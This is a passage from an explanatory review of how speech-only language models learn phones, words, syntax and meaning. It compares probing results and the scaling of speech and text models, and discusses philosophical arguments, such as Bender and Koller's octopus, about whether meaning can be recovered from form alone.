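7. similarity of meaning between words
8. word classes
9. the grammatical links between the words of a sentence

For comparison, they applied the same measurements to a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 900 hours of everyday noises without speech.

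The acoustic scores levelled off first, after about 10,000 of the 100,000 training steps. Around the same point, the scores for phones, syllables and words began to exceed those of the model trained on noises. The scores for word classes did so at about step 25,000, and those for sentence structure at about step 50,000. When the researchers doubled the length of training, only the scores for sentence structure kept improving consistently. In the HuBERT models that learned from refined clusters, the levels developed more nearly in parallel.

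The test for word classes used 50 nouns, 50 verbs, 50 adjectives and 50 adverbs. The researchers fitted the measure on some words and scored it on others, so it could not rely on memorised words. It might still have relied partly on word endings, which often differ between classes in Dutch, as well as on surrounding words, as in the table of "baby" and "bit".

Sentence structure needed a more elaborate measure. Linguists can draw a sentence as a tree of links, each joining a word to the word it depends on. In "the baby on the staircase slept", "baby" and "slept" are one link apart in the tree but four words apart in the sentence. The probe searches for a transformation of the model's states that makes the distances between them match the distances in the tree. It then rebuilds a tree from the transformed states and is scored on the share of links that are correct.

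Many links join neighbouring words, so a probe could score fairly well by linking every word to the next. In the example, this simple chain gets two of the five links right. De Heer Kloots and colleagues therefore compared the rebuilt trees with both the grammatical trees and simple chains. The trees from all the models trained on speech eventually matched the grammar better than the chain, while those from the model trained on noises matched the chain better. This is good evidence that the models trained on speech had learned something about sentences beyond word order.

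The evidence has limits. The "true" trees came from a program that analysed the transcripts and gets about 88 percent of links right. All the test sentences came from audiobooks read by one man, and the researchers used transcripts to mark where each word began and ended. They did not train a model on another language, so it is unclear how much of the structure the models learned from Dutch in particular.

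Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, found a similar order in English, with phonemes before words and words before sentence structure. They estimate that the networks needed between 100 and 10,000 times as much data as children. For example, the arrangement of vowels in a wav2vec 2.0 model emerged after about a billion words, counting repetitions, while children hear around 10 million words in their first year. According to de Heer Kloots and colleagues, the trees Orhan's team recovered from a model trained on 900 hours of speech were nearly as accurate as trees from text models. A few hundred hours can therefore be enough if the model trains on them many times.

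### From single words to pairs

*Basic syntax from speech* (Beguš, Lu and Wang, 2023) studies what a network produces, whereas probes examine what a model's states contain. It looks at the simplest step toward grammar, putting one word after another. The system has three networks. A generator turns random numbers and a short code into a second of audio, without access to any recordings. A second network classifies clips as real or generated, and a third predicts the code from the audio. The generator improves by producing audio that the second network classifies as real and from which the third can recover the code.

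In one experiment, the real recordings were single English words: "oily", "rag", "suit", "year" and "water", with about 600 recordings of each. The generator learned to use different codes for different words, and one code produced "suit" nine times out of ten. During training, the numbers in the codes were always 0 or 1. When the researchers put in negative numbers, the network often produced two words in a row. One such code produced "suit year" eight times out of ten, and another produced "rag year" just as often. A network trained on a different set of words occasionally produced "box under water".

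In another experiment, the network trained on "greasy", "suit" and "water", alone and in pairs, but never on "greasy" and "suit" together. One code outside the training range produced "greasy suit" 17 times out of 20. The networks also repeated words, as in "greasy greasy", though no training recording contained a repetition. About 9 percent of 31,250 outputs from one network contained one.

The training did not reward the networks for joining words, and a clip with two words should have been easy for the judge to reject. Beguš and colleagues suggest that the generator joins words because it learns by imitation and never copies recordings directly. They also trained another network on one clip at a time, and it still produced strings of words, which ruled out the mixing of several training clips in one update as the cause.

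But grammar requires much more than joining words. "Suit year" follows no rule of English, and the network could not have learned one from its recordings, which were all single words. Beguš and colleagues acknowledge that they used only five words and did not test whether the combinations mean anything. They also had to set the codes to values that never occur in training to get the pairs. The experiment shows that a network can combine familiar pieces of sound in new ways without a built-in mechanism for doing so.

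### Containing a structure and using a rule

Tests on speech models suggest that a model might hold a sentence's structure in its states without using it to predict anything. Classifiers read sentence structure from HuBERT's states with over 90 percent accuracy, but speech-only language models built on SpidR units preferred grammatical sentences only about 60 percent of the time. The comparison is loose because the models and their inputs differ, but it still shows that high classifier accuracy does not guarantee that a model will prefer grammatical sentences.

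Because a probe learns from labelled examples, it can find a combination of numbers in the model's states that tracks sentence structure, even if the model never uses that combination. Researchers could test whether the model uses this information by removing it and checking whether predictions get worse where they depend on sentence structure. De Heer Kloots and colleagues propose a similar experiment during training. If models need words before they can learn how words relate, suppressing what they encode about words should delay or prevent them from learning sentence structure.

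Such an experiment would show whether the model uses the structure, but not which rule it has learned. A probe trained on ordinary sentences can't distinguish the linear rule for questions from the hierarchical one, because the two rules agree on most of those sentences. To tell them apart, researchers would have to adapt the tests that Yang and colleagues and Yamaguchi and colleagues ran on text. They would train a model on recordings without sentences like "Will the dog that can swim bark?" and then check which question the model assigns a higher probability.

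## How far speech-only language models get with more data

Between 2021 and November 2026, the largest training sets for speech-only language models grew from thousands of hours to millions. The models' scores on the standard tests rose as the training sets grew, but much more slowly than those of text models.

### From sound to units and back

Most of these systems follow a design that Kushal Lakhotia and colleagues introduced in 2021. Engineers train its parts separately:

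1. **Encoder.** A self-supervised network such as HuBERT or SpidR turns a recording into internal states, typically 50 per second.
2. **Speech units.** A clustering program replaces each state with the number of its nearest cluster. Software usually merges neighbouring repeats, so that 12 12 12 87 87 becomes 12 87.
3. **Next-unit predictor.** A transformer learns to predict each unit from the ones before it.
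4. **Synthesiser.** One small network estimates how long each unit should last, and another turns the units back into sound.

To produce new speech, the system converts a few seconds of a recording into units, adds new units one at a time and turns the sequence into sound. None of the system's four parts needs a transcript. In *GSLM2*, Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues (2026) trained the part that produces sound on just 24 hours of read speech.

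### Four tests

The standard tests use only the first three parts. Each item is a pair of recordings, so random guessing scores 50 percent. The model passes an item if it gives the correct recording the higher average probability per unit.

| Test | Correct recording | Wrong recording |
|---|---|---|
| sWuggy (words) | "brick" | "blick" |
| sBLIMP (grammar) | "dogs eat meat" | "dogs eats meat" |
| Topic StoryCloze | A four-sentence story and its real ending | The same story with the ending of another story |
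| Spoken StoryCloze | A four-sentence story and its real ending | The same story with a plausible-sounding ending that doesn't fit |

Suppose Anna burns a cake an hour before a party, and the story ends "She bought another one on the way." In the topic test, the wrong ending might be "The goalkeeper saved the last shot." A learner can reject that because goalkeepers rarely come up in talk about cakes. In the harder test, the wrong ending might be "Anna was proud of how well it had turned out", which stays on the topic but contradicts the story.

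### Slower progress than text

Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, measured how quickly such scores improve with more training. They trained over 50 speech models, the largest with 823 million parameters, on up to 160,000 hours of English, and compared them with text models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Scores for both kinds of model followed a power law until they began to level off: score ∝ C^γ, where C is the amount of computation used in training and γ determines how much a model gains from more of it.

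| Test | γ for text | γ for speech | Extra computation a speech model needs to match a text model's gain from 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.066 | 0.021 | about 1,400 times |
| Story topic | 0.039 | 0.025 | about 36 times |
| Harder story test | 0.046 | 0.017 | about 500 times |

With ten times the computation, a text model's grammar score grows by a factor of 10^0.066, or 1.16, and a speech model's by 10^0.021, or 1.05. A score of 60 would therefore rise to about 70 for text but only to 63 for speech. To reach 70, the speech model would need 10^(0.066/0.021), or about 1,400 times the computation. Cuervo and Marxer describe speech models as improving up to three orders of magnitude more slowly than text models. The gap in computation grows with scale, because matching each further tenfold increase for text would require another 1,400-fold increase for speech.

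Cuervo and Marxer consider their extrapolations optimistic. Scores level off near their ceiling, and the text models they used had probably trained for too long, which makes text look less efficient than it is. But they may have overestimated how much training speech models need, because they used the same training settings at every scale, which is known to be inefficient.

Cuervo and Marxer's best speech model scored 61.3 percent on grammar, 78.0 on story topic and 56.7 on the harder story test. The largest text model scored 80.0, 97.5 and 76.2, and people score 90.2 and 79.9 on the two story tests. The speech model's results depended partly on text, because 72,000 of the 160,000 hours of training audio were computer-generated short stories read aloud by a speech synthesiser. Models trained on these stories did better on the story tests than models trained on the same amount of audiobooks.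 Cuervo and Marxer suggest this is because their models could take in only about a dozen sentences at once, while the plot of an audiobook runs over many pages. A system that learns only from recordings might find short stories in a radio archive, but it could not turn written ones into speech.

### Why sound costs more than text

A second of conversation contains about three words, or about four tokens (words or pieces of words) for a text model. The spectrograms in *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues, 2026) have 80 slices per second, so a model learning from them must process about 20 times as many items to get the same words.

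The length of speech sequences accounts for only part of the difficulty. In *Why Do Speech Language Models Fail to Generate Semantically Coherent Outputs?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) separated the causes by preparing about 50,000 hours of audiobooks in several forms and training a 1.1-billion-parameter network on each. In one form they wrote out the phones, repeating each for as long as it lasted, so "had" might become h h a a a a d d d. This version is as long as a sequence of speech units but has no errors or variation in the labels.

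The last column of the table gives *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a separate text model predicts a model's new sentences. A perplexity of 50 means that the text model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Form of the recordings | Items per second | Words (%) | Grammar (%) | Story topic (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
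| Text in word pieces | 4.5 | 85.1 | 74.9 | 73.6 | 51 |
| Text in letters | 14.5 | 85.6 | 73.3 | 66.0 | 55 |
| Phones | 10 | 85.8 | 74.5 | 66.6 | 69 |
| Phones, repeated for their duration | 50 | 85.5 | 66.2 | 58.3 | 130 |
| HuBERT units | 50 | 50.8 | 57.3 | 52.9 | 313 |

Replacing letters with phones made little difference to the three test scores. Repeating the phones didn't affect the word score, but it lowered each of the other two by about eight points. Switching to HuBERT units then lowered all three scores, and the word score fell almost to chance.

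Wang and colleagues attribute this last drop to accent, melody and voice, which affect the units. The same spoken word can therefore become many different strings of units, unlike a written word, which is always the same string of letters. If each of a word's five phones could appear as any of four units, the word would have 4⁵, or 1,024, possible spellings. A learner would encounter most of them rarely or never, so it would have to generalise across them to recognise the word.

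The near-chance word score is specific to this setup, which used 2,048 clusters and did not merge repeats. Lakhotia's much smaller 2021 system merged them and scored 64.8 percent after training on 6,000 hours of speech. Wang's result is therefore better evidence that variation in the units is a major obstacle than of how large that obstacle must be.

Speech also has no equivalent of Wikipedia, a large collection dense with facts, as Ramapuram and colleagues point out. Conversation returns to the same everyday topics, so an extra hour of it may teach a model less than the same number of words from an encyclopedia.

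### Sixteen billion parameters without units

Cutting speech into units discards information, so Ramapuram and colleagues at Apple tried to model speech without units. They used *diffusion*, the method behind many image generators. During training, they add random noise to the spectrogram of a stretch of speech, and the network learns to remove it, given the seconds that came before. To generate speech, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step.

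A diffusion model doesn't readily give the probability of a particular recording, so the paired tests don't work on it. Instead, the team used software to transcribe the phones in the generated speech, then compared how often each sequence of up to five phones occurred there and in real speech. The models also improved predictably on this measure with more computation.

The largest model had 16 billion parameters and trained on tens of millions of hours of conversation. Given five minutes of speech, it could continue for one more minute. Its output had several speakers, several languages and convincing emotion, but the team reports that long-form coherence "remains elusive". Even this model had indirect help from text, because part of its input came from Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI trained on recordings paired with text.

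Ramapuram and colleagues conclude that making speech models bigger is impractical unless someone finds a better representation of speech or a better kind of model, or adds text. Their results support the emphasis on representation. They had estimated from the smaller models, which used only spectrograms, that prediction error could never fall below 0.0055, however large the model. The 16-billion-parameter model, with its richer input from Whisper, reached 0.0047, so the limit came from the design of the smaller models and not from speech itself.

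### Units from six layers at once

Seven months later, Higuchi and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published GSLM2, which uses a better representation. It keeps the four-part design but changes the encoder and the predictor.

The new encoder, SpidR 2.0, was trained on 960 hours of audiobooks. It keeps the original SpidR's teacher and student networks but replaces the reference points with a small scoring layer. Both networks share this layer, which gives each frame a probability for each of 256 codes. Training can adjust the layer directly, so the codes improve along with the rest of the network and no separate clustering step is needed afterwards.

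The codes become useless if every frame gets the same one or if every frame is spread evenly over all of them. To prevent this, training minimises the uncertainty about each frame's code minus the uncertainty about the overall mix of codes. Suppose there were only two codes. If half the frames certainly had code 1 and the other half certainly had code 2, the uncertainty would be 0 bits per frame and 1 bit for the mix, giving the ideal difference of −1. If every frame certainly had code 1, both figures would be 0, and if every frame were split evenly between the codes, both would be 1. The difference would be 0 in either case, which is worse than the ideal.

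SpidR 2.0 got 2.8 percent of ABX comparisons wrong on average, against 3.9 percent for SpidR. Its units last about 70 to 90 milliseconds, compared with about 40 for SpidR. The average phone in these recordings lasts 82 milliseconds, excluding silence. Longer units should reduce the stray switches that spoiled the phoneme transcriptions of earlier systems.

Units from the encoder's shallower layers gave the best results on the word and grammar tests, and units from deeper layers did better on story topics. Earlier systems had to choose one layer. GSLM2 takes units from six of the 12 layers, so each moment of speech has six labels, and the predictor uses all six to predict the next unit in each layer. This version scored 78.9 percent on story topics. Higuchi and colleagues also trained a version with six identical copies of the units from the best single layer, which scored 74.4 percent, about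 the same as a model with one copy (74.7). The improvement therefore came from the variety of information and not from having more labels.

GSLM2 trained without transcripts, but its engineers used knowledge of English to build it. They picked the six layers by trying them on practice versions of the tests, though this choice probably matters little, since using all eight layers still clearly beat using one. Software trained on transcribed speech helped select English recordings. The engineers also guided the encoder's design with ABX scores, which require known phonemes. A learner with only recordings would need another way to compare encoders.

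### Six million hours

The table gives speech-only systems' scores on the four tests, in percent. Moshi is a speech model that Alexandre Défossez and colleagues released in 2024, and its scores are for a version trained only on speech.

| System | Parameters | Hours of speech | Words | Grammar | Story topic | Harder story test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakhotia's system (2021) | 100 million | 6,000 | 64.8 | 54.2 | 66.6 | 53.3 |
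| Moshi, speech only (2024) | 7 billion | 7 million | 74.8 | 59.9 | 80.9 | 56.9 |
| GSLM2, audiobooks (2026) | 1.2 billion | 60,000 | 79.3 | 71.8 | 84.5 | 57.6 |
| GSLM2, conversation (2026) | 6.5 billion | 6 million | 80.7 | 72.9 | 90.5 | 63.2 |

Better speech units helped more than large amounts of extra data. The smaller GSLM2 model beat Moshi on every test after training on less than a hundredth as much speech. Increasing GSLM2's training data from 60,000 to 6 million hours raised scores by only about one point each on words and grammar, but by about six points on each story test. This comparison between the two GSLM2 models is rough, because the larger one also trained on a different kind of speech.

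Six million hours is also far more speech than any child hears. It is almost 1,900 times the 3,200 hours that Lavechin and colleagues used to represent a child's first three years in their simulation.

Higuchi and colleagues trained text models on transcripts of the same recordings to measure how far speech models lag behind text models. They averaged the scores on word, grammar and topic tests and fitted the error (100 minus the score) to a power law, error = a × N^(−γ), where N is the number of hours. The exponent γ was 0.040 for models built on SpidR units, 0.060 for GSLM2 and 0.073 for text. Ten times as much data therefore cuts the error by about 9 percent with SpidR units, 13 percent with GSLM2 and 15 percent with text.

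From such trends, they estimate that a SpidR-based model trained on 6 million hours of speech would need roughly 10,000 times as much to match the text model, and that GSLM2 would need roughly 100 times as much. GSLM2 therefore narrowed the gap about a hundredfold, but it would still need 600 million hours. The text model's error also falls faster, so the gap should widen again as both get more data. If the trends held, even the text model would need about 13,000 times as much data to halve its error, and GSLM2 would need about 100,000 times as much.

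### The gap that remains

A second benchmark, a spoken version of LongTail-Swap, shows larger gaps. It contrasts "The cat is sleeping on the mat" with "The boat is sleeping on the mat" (word choice), "He couldn't sleep last night" with "He couldn't sleeping last night" (word form), and "The strategist analyzes" with "The strategists analyzes" (agreement). The table compares 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on the same 60,000 hours of audiobooks or on their transcripts.

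| Test | SpidR units (%) | GSLM2 (%) | Text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 73.9 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| Grammar (sBLIMP) | 62.4 | 71.8 | 71.5 |
| Story topic | 75.1 | 84.5 | 89.2 |
| Harder story test | 52.8 | 57.6 | 54.6 |
| Word choice | 66.4 | 79.5 | 87.3 |
| Word form | 65.5 | 78.5 | 94.2 |
| Agreement | 60.7 | 69.9 | 85.4 |

GSLM2 seems to have caught up with text models on sBLIMP, but on newer tests it trails them by about 16 points on word form and agreement, which are also part of grammar. Flaws in the sBLIMP recordings partly explain the difference. In some of the ungrammatical sentences, the speech synthesiser spelled out a capitalised word such as "WHO" letter by letter, so a model can identify those sentences by their odd pronunciation. When Higuchi and colleagues gave a text model automatic transcripts of the recordings instead of the original sentences, its score rose from 66.8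 to 71.0 percent, partly for this reason. The newer tests avoid these clues and have far more sentence pairs on word form and agreement, so they are probably the better guide. On these tests, GSLM2 lagged not only on rare words but also on words that occur hundreds of times in the training data.

The gap between speech-only and text models widens with noisier recordings. Higuchi and colleagues trained models on 6,000 hours of speech from the European Parliament, which has more varied voices, rooms and microphones than audiobooks. On the English word test, GSLM2 trailed the text model by 11.4 points, compared with 3.2 points for the same amount of audiobooks. On grammar tests, GSLM2 scored 69.4 percent in French against the text model's 95.0, and 72.3 percent in German against 88.9. A radio archive would probably fall somewhere between audiobooks and parliamentary speech.

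On the harder story test, the text model trained on 60,000 hours of transcripts also did little better than guessing, so at that scale the difficulty isn't specific to sound. GSLM2's 63.2 percent after 6 million hours is a real improvement but well short of the 79.9 percent that people score. Commercial models also trained on enormous amounts of text do far better, with OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 scoring 99.6 percent and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 99.4. Those models had to name the better of two recordings, whereas GSLM2's score comes from comparing probabilities, but this difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 36 points. Whether a high score on either story test shows that a model grasps meaning is a separate question.

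Higuchi and colleagues also had each model listen to about three seconds of an audiobook and continue it for up to ten seconds. Software transcribed the result, and a language model graded the transcript from 1 to 5, where 3 means that the main meaning is recoverable despite a substantial flaw or several small ones. At a standard randomness setting, GSLM2 averaged 3.60 after training on 60,000 hours, the text model 3.27, and the real continuations about 4.5. GSLM2 can keep a sentence or two going about as well as a text model that learned from the same books. However, no people judged the speech, and ten seconds is too short to test the long-form coherence that the Apple team found missing.

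### Adding text to the training

*Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (Chou, Zhou and Livescu, 2026) measured how much a speech model gains from text by training three otherwise similar models on the same 10,000 hours. One learned to continue speech, one learned to continue transcripts, and one learned to do both, generating text slightly ahead of speech. The study then measured the perplexity of the words each model produced when continuing three-second prompts.

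On one collection of varied internet recordings, perplexity was about 185 for the speech-only model, 53 for the model with both speech and text, and 30 for the text-only model. Training the speech-only model on 4.5 times as many hours lowered its perplexity only to about 150. Llama-Mimi, a speech-only system from another group, also reached 53, but it had about 16 times as many parameters as the model with both and trained on 24 times as much speech.

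Chou and colleagues compared how often sequences of five phones occurred in generated and real speech, as the Apple team had done. By this measure, the speech-only model was almost as close to real speech as the model with text. It also kept the voice of the prompt better. Speech alone thus seems to be enough for learning which sounds follow one another, and text mainly helps with what the sentences say.

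All three models, like Llama-Mimi, started from a text model trained on written English. The "speech-only" model had therefore already learned from text, which a learner given only recordings would not have, and it still did badly. Starting from a text model also doesn't make up for poor units. TWIST, which has 13 billion parameters, started from a text model and then trained on 150,000 hours of speech. It scored 74.5 percent on words and 59.2 percent on grammar, well below the smaller GSLM2, which was trained from scratch.

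How a model uses text also matters. In *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions*, Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026) trained a model to listen to speech and then continue it one word at a time, predicting each word as text before saying it. Its perplexity was 58.9, compared with 151.7 for a speech-only model of the same size. Another model, trained on sequences that alternated between speech and text but not required to write each word before saying it, did no better than the speech-only model. Both methods require a transcript matched word by word to each recording, which is much more help than a library of unrelated writing in the same language.

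## Whether meaning can be recovered from sound patterns alone

Even a high score on the story tests would not show that a model knows what a cake is. "Meaning" can include both relations among expressions and reference, the link between the word "rain" and actual rain. The relations include which expressions are similar, which rule each other out, and which *entail* others, as "it is raining" entails "something is falling from the sky". Patterns of use can reveal many of these relations, but researchers disagree about whether they can ever reveal reference.

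### A language with four sentences

Suppose a learner has recordings of a language with only four sentences: "fep", "dax", "mib" and "zol". Each day someone says two sentences, choosing each at random from those that are true that day, with repeats allowed. The table shows the counts over 400 days.

| Said first | then "fep" | then "dax" | then "mib" | then "zol" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fep" | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
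| "dax" | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| "mib" | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| "zol" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

After "fep", people said "mib" as often as they repeated "fep", which suggests that "mib" is true whenever "fep" is. The reverse doesn't hold, because after "mib" they said "fep" only half as often as they repeated "mib". In the same way, "mib" is true whenever "dax" is. "Fep" and "dax" are never true together, and "zol" is never true with any of the other three.

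Suppose speakers are discussing the weather in a place where it rains a quarter of the time, snows a quarter of the time and is dry the other half. "Fep" means "it is raining", "dax" means "it is snowing", "mib" means "something is falling from the sky" and "zol" means "nothing is falling". The word counts would be identical if the speakers were describing orders in a café where a quarter of the customers have tea, a quarter have coffee and half have a cold drink. "Mib" would then mean "a hot drink", so the counts alone cannot show which meaning is correct.

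### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that no system can learn meaning from the form of language alone. Their argument has four premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, chiefly what speakers intend to achieve, such as getting someone to open a window.
2. A language model's training data contain only *form*, the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds.
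3. Form alone does not carry enough information to work out the relation.
4. More form doesn't help, because people always have new things to talk about.

They support the third premise with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus that is very good at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict one islander's replies. Then it cuts the cable and replies in that islander's place. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can only send a compliment that it has often seen after similar messages. The islander may accept this, but only because human listeners assume that a message has a meaning and supply one. The octopus couldn't build the catapult, since it doesn't know which objects "rope" and "coconut" refer to. When a bear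 attacks the islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

The bear is the weaker part of Bender and Koller's octopus story. When they put the same emergency to GPT-2 in 2019, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots produce sensible advice, partly because people have written a great deal about bears. The octopus fails mainly because the two islanders' messages cover so little. The coconut is a better test, because it isn't obvious that any amount of writing about coconuts would let an octopus that has never seen land pick one out from a row of objects.

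### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first premise. People understand "justice", although nobody can point to it, and "aphid-sized accordion", although no such thing exists. Even for ordinary objects, reference may not matter most. A postage stamp made of clear glass would still be a stamp as long as people paid for it and attached it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, a word's meaning is largely its *conceptual role*, or its relations to other concepts. For "stamp", these include payment, letters and delivery.

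Piantadosi and Hill think text can reveal these roles because people's concepts shaped what they wrote, just as astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity caused them. Some experiments support this view. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that a model trained only on text had recovered important parts of the arrangement of colours. In the same year, Patel and Pavlick found that a text model needed only a few examples connecting words to the world to match its own structure to the world's. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that what people blind from birth have learned about animals' appearance from language agrees with sighted people's knowledge on most points, but not on colour. Unlike the octopus, however, these people have touched and heard animals.

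*Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) objects that words without referents are irrelevant, because children are in contact with the world before they can refer to anything and learn to talk about imaginary things later. This is a good reply to the accordion example, but it matters less for a word such as "postage stamp", whose role the octopus could partly learn.

The two sides partly agree about the octopus. Piantadosi and Hill accept that it lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like, and Bender and Koller accept that models learn a useful reflection of meaning. They disagree over whether the octopus grasps some of the meaning or none. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial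 sense.

Another reply is that speakers needn't be in contact with what they talk about. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived it, because they belong to a community with a history of using the name. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that language models may inherit reference similarly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns against making it too easy to count as a member of such a community, and it is doubtful that an alien who only overhears our broadcasts would count. Even if the alien's word "coconut" did refer to coconuts, that would not help the alien find one.

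### Entailment from probabilities

The counting test for "fep" and "mib" generalizes under certain conditions. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, assume that speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe to be true. They prove that a sentence x entails a sentence y exactly when a speaker who has said x is as likely to say y next as to repeat x. If there were days when "fep" was true and "mib" was false, people could say "fep, fep" on those days but not "fep, mib", so "fep, mib" would be less common overall. If the two are equally probable, "mib" must be true whenever "fep" is.

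Real speakers don't choose at random. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that they try to tell listeners something new without saying more than they need to. For speakers who follow this principle strictly, Merrill and colleagues prove that x entails y exactly when

P(x, then y) ÷ P(x, then stop) = P(y, then y) ÷ P(y, then stop)

The left side of the test compares adding y after x with stopping, and the right side compares repeating y with stopping. If x entails y, a listener who has heard x learns nothing new from y, so adding y is as pointless as saying it twice. According to a later correction, rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other can also pass the test.

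The proof assumes a learner that knows the true probabilities. Merrill and colleagues estimate that a learner relying on counts would need about 10¹⁰ sentences to test four-word sentences and about 10¹⁷ to test ten-word ones. If sentences average ten words, 10¹⁰ of them would take about 1,200 years to speak continuously at the pace of Kamper's audiobooks, and 10¹⁷ would take about 12 billion years. A model that generalises from similar sentences should need fewer. In a toy language, a model that predicted each sentence from the previous two did better than raw counts.

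In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the entailment test on real language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. It detected entailment well above chance, and generally did so more accurately with better models. But on general collections of sentence pairs, the test worked in the opposite direction, because entailed sentences were more likely to follow than the theory predicts.

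The probable reason is that people repeat themselves. One restaurant reviewer complained of finding a lemon in a beer and then added "Not an orange- a lemon." Others end with a summary, or with a conclusion the reader could already have drawn. Merrill and colleagues found that between 0.2 and 1.9 percent of sentences in six collections of text followed from the five sentences before them. Speakers who avoided all redundancy would produce at most about one such sentence in 100,000.

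This reversal would be a serious problem for a learner that has only recordings. The researchers noticed it because people had already labelled which pairs were entailments. A learner without labels could read the scores backwards, and it couldn't fix this by reversing them all, because sentences with "and" and "or" mostly followed the original theory.

### Words whose meaning depends on context

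In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) give the learner a way to check whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. If every expression has the same value in every context, as "2 + 6" always equals 8, the learner can group all expressions by value. It goes through every possible string in a fixed order and labels each expression with the first string that equals it.

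The method can fail when the value of an expression depends on context. Suppose many short programs each contain a different number n and print whether n is less than a secret number M. If M is infinite, every program prints "true". A learner that has checked finitely many programs can't rule out a finite M just above the largest n it has checked, which is the same weakness that Gold's opponent exploits.

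The proof requires the learner to be certain about unlimited numbers. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find M quickly by repeatedly halving the range. Experiments are therefore better evidence about how much context matters in practice. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports that models trained only on expressions in a logical language learned to evaluate them, but did much worse when the expressions' values depended on context. Human languages have many words like "I", "here" and "that", whose reference changes with the speaker and the situation.

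Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, calculate how much is lost when a listener hears an utterance without its context. Mandarin speakers can ask "have chewing gum?" and leave out "you" if the situation makes it clear. In about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth left out the pronoun. Without context, even the best possible listener could name the intended pronoun in at most about 93 percent of all the lines. Repeating the pronoun when it was present and guessing "I" when it wasn't was correct for 85 percent, and six language models did little better.

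This limit would also apply to a native speaker who saw one subtitle at a time, so it doesn't show that text is insufficient for learning what words mean. Cheng and Cotterell also count the earlier conversation as context, and recordings include that conversation. A learner with only recordings misses what the speakers can see and what they already know about each other.

### Two words that can trade places

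If "fep" and "dax" trade places throughout the recordings of the four-sentence language, every count in the table stays the same. "Fep" could therefore mean rain and "dax" snow, or the other way round. Neither four hundred million days of recordings nor a perfect language model could determine which is right, because both translations predict exactly the same speech. The entailment proofs are consistent with this because they recover only relations, which the swap doesn't change.

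In a language where "fep" means rain and "dax" means snow, "fep" would be more frequent than "dax" if rain were twice as common as snow. A learner could use that difference to tell which word means which, but only if it knew that rain is more common than snow where the speakers live. Learning what words refer to therefore requires both differences in how the words are used and knowledge of matching differences between things in the world.

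A sound archive may help a learner recover meaning because it can contain sounds other than speech. If the recordings with "fep" have a pattering noise in the background and those with "dax" do not, the learner can connect "fep" to something outside the language. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could learn meaning from form combined with such evidence, to the extent that the evidence reflects what speakers intend.

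### How much symmetry a real language has

Languages in which people discuss numbers, physics and everyday events allow far fewer swaps. For example, 1 is the only positive whole number that is not the sum of two positive whole numbers, 2 is 1 + 1, 3 is 2 + 1, and so on. If an archive contains enough correct sums, no two words for these numbers can be swapped without making some of the sums false. Including negative numbers allows one swap, because changing every sign turns 2 + 3 = 5 into −2 + −3 = −5, which is also true. Multiplication rules out this swap, because 2 × 3 = 6 becomes (−2) × (−3) = −6, which is false.

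Swapping the meanings of "hot" and "cold" would also require swapping "fire" with "ice", "summer" with "winter" and "melt" with "freeze". The swaps fail with numbers, because nothing can be colder than −273.15°C, while the centre of the Sun is at about 15 million degrees. Everyday causes also have a direction. Dropped glasses break and broken ones don't reassemble themselves, so "before" and "after" can't be swapped either.

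An alien with only an archive of recorded speech would find it hard to tell which side is "left" and which is "right". Learning that most people write with their right hand wouldn't help if it had never seen a person. Most physical laws work equally well in a mirror, but in 1957 Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues reported an exception. When they lined up the nuclei of radioactive cobalt atoms in a magnetic field, more electrons came out in one direction than the other, and the mirror image of this pattern doesn't occur. An alien that understood a description of the experiment could repeat it and find out which side is left. Without such a description, it might swap "left" and "right" throughout the archive and never notice.

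Anders Søgaard goes further, arguing that reference itself is probably learnable from raw text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* summarises his case as being that the deeper statistics of which words occur together are stable across languages and across other kinds of data, such as images. A learner could then match the structure of a language to the structure of what it perceives. This seems plausible for a learner that perceives much the same world as the speakers, but it does not show that text alone is enough, because the perceptions must come from another source. Even if only one match exists, the learner still needs a practical method for finding it.

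### Quine's rabbit

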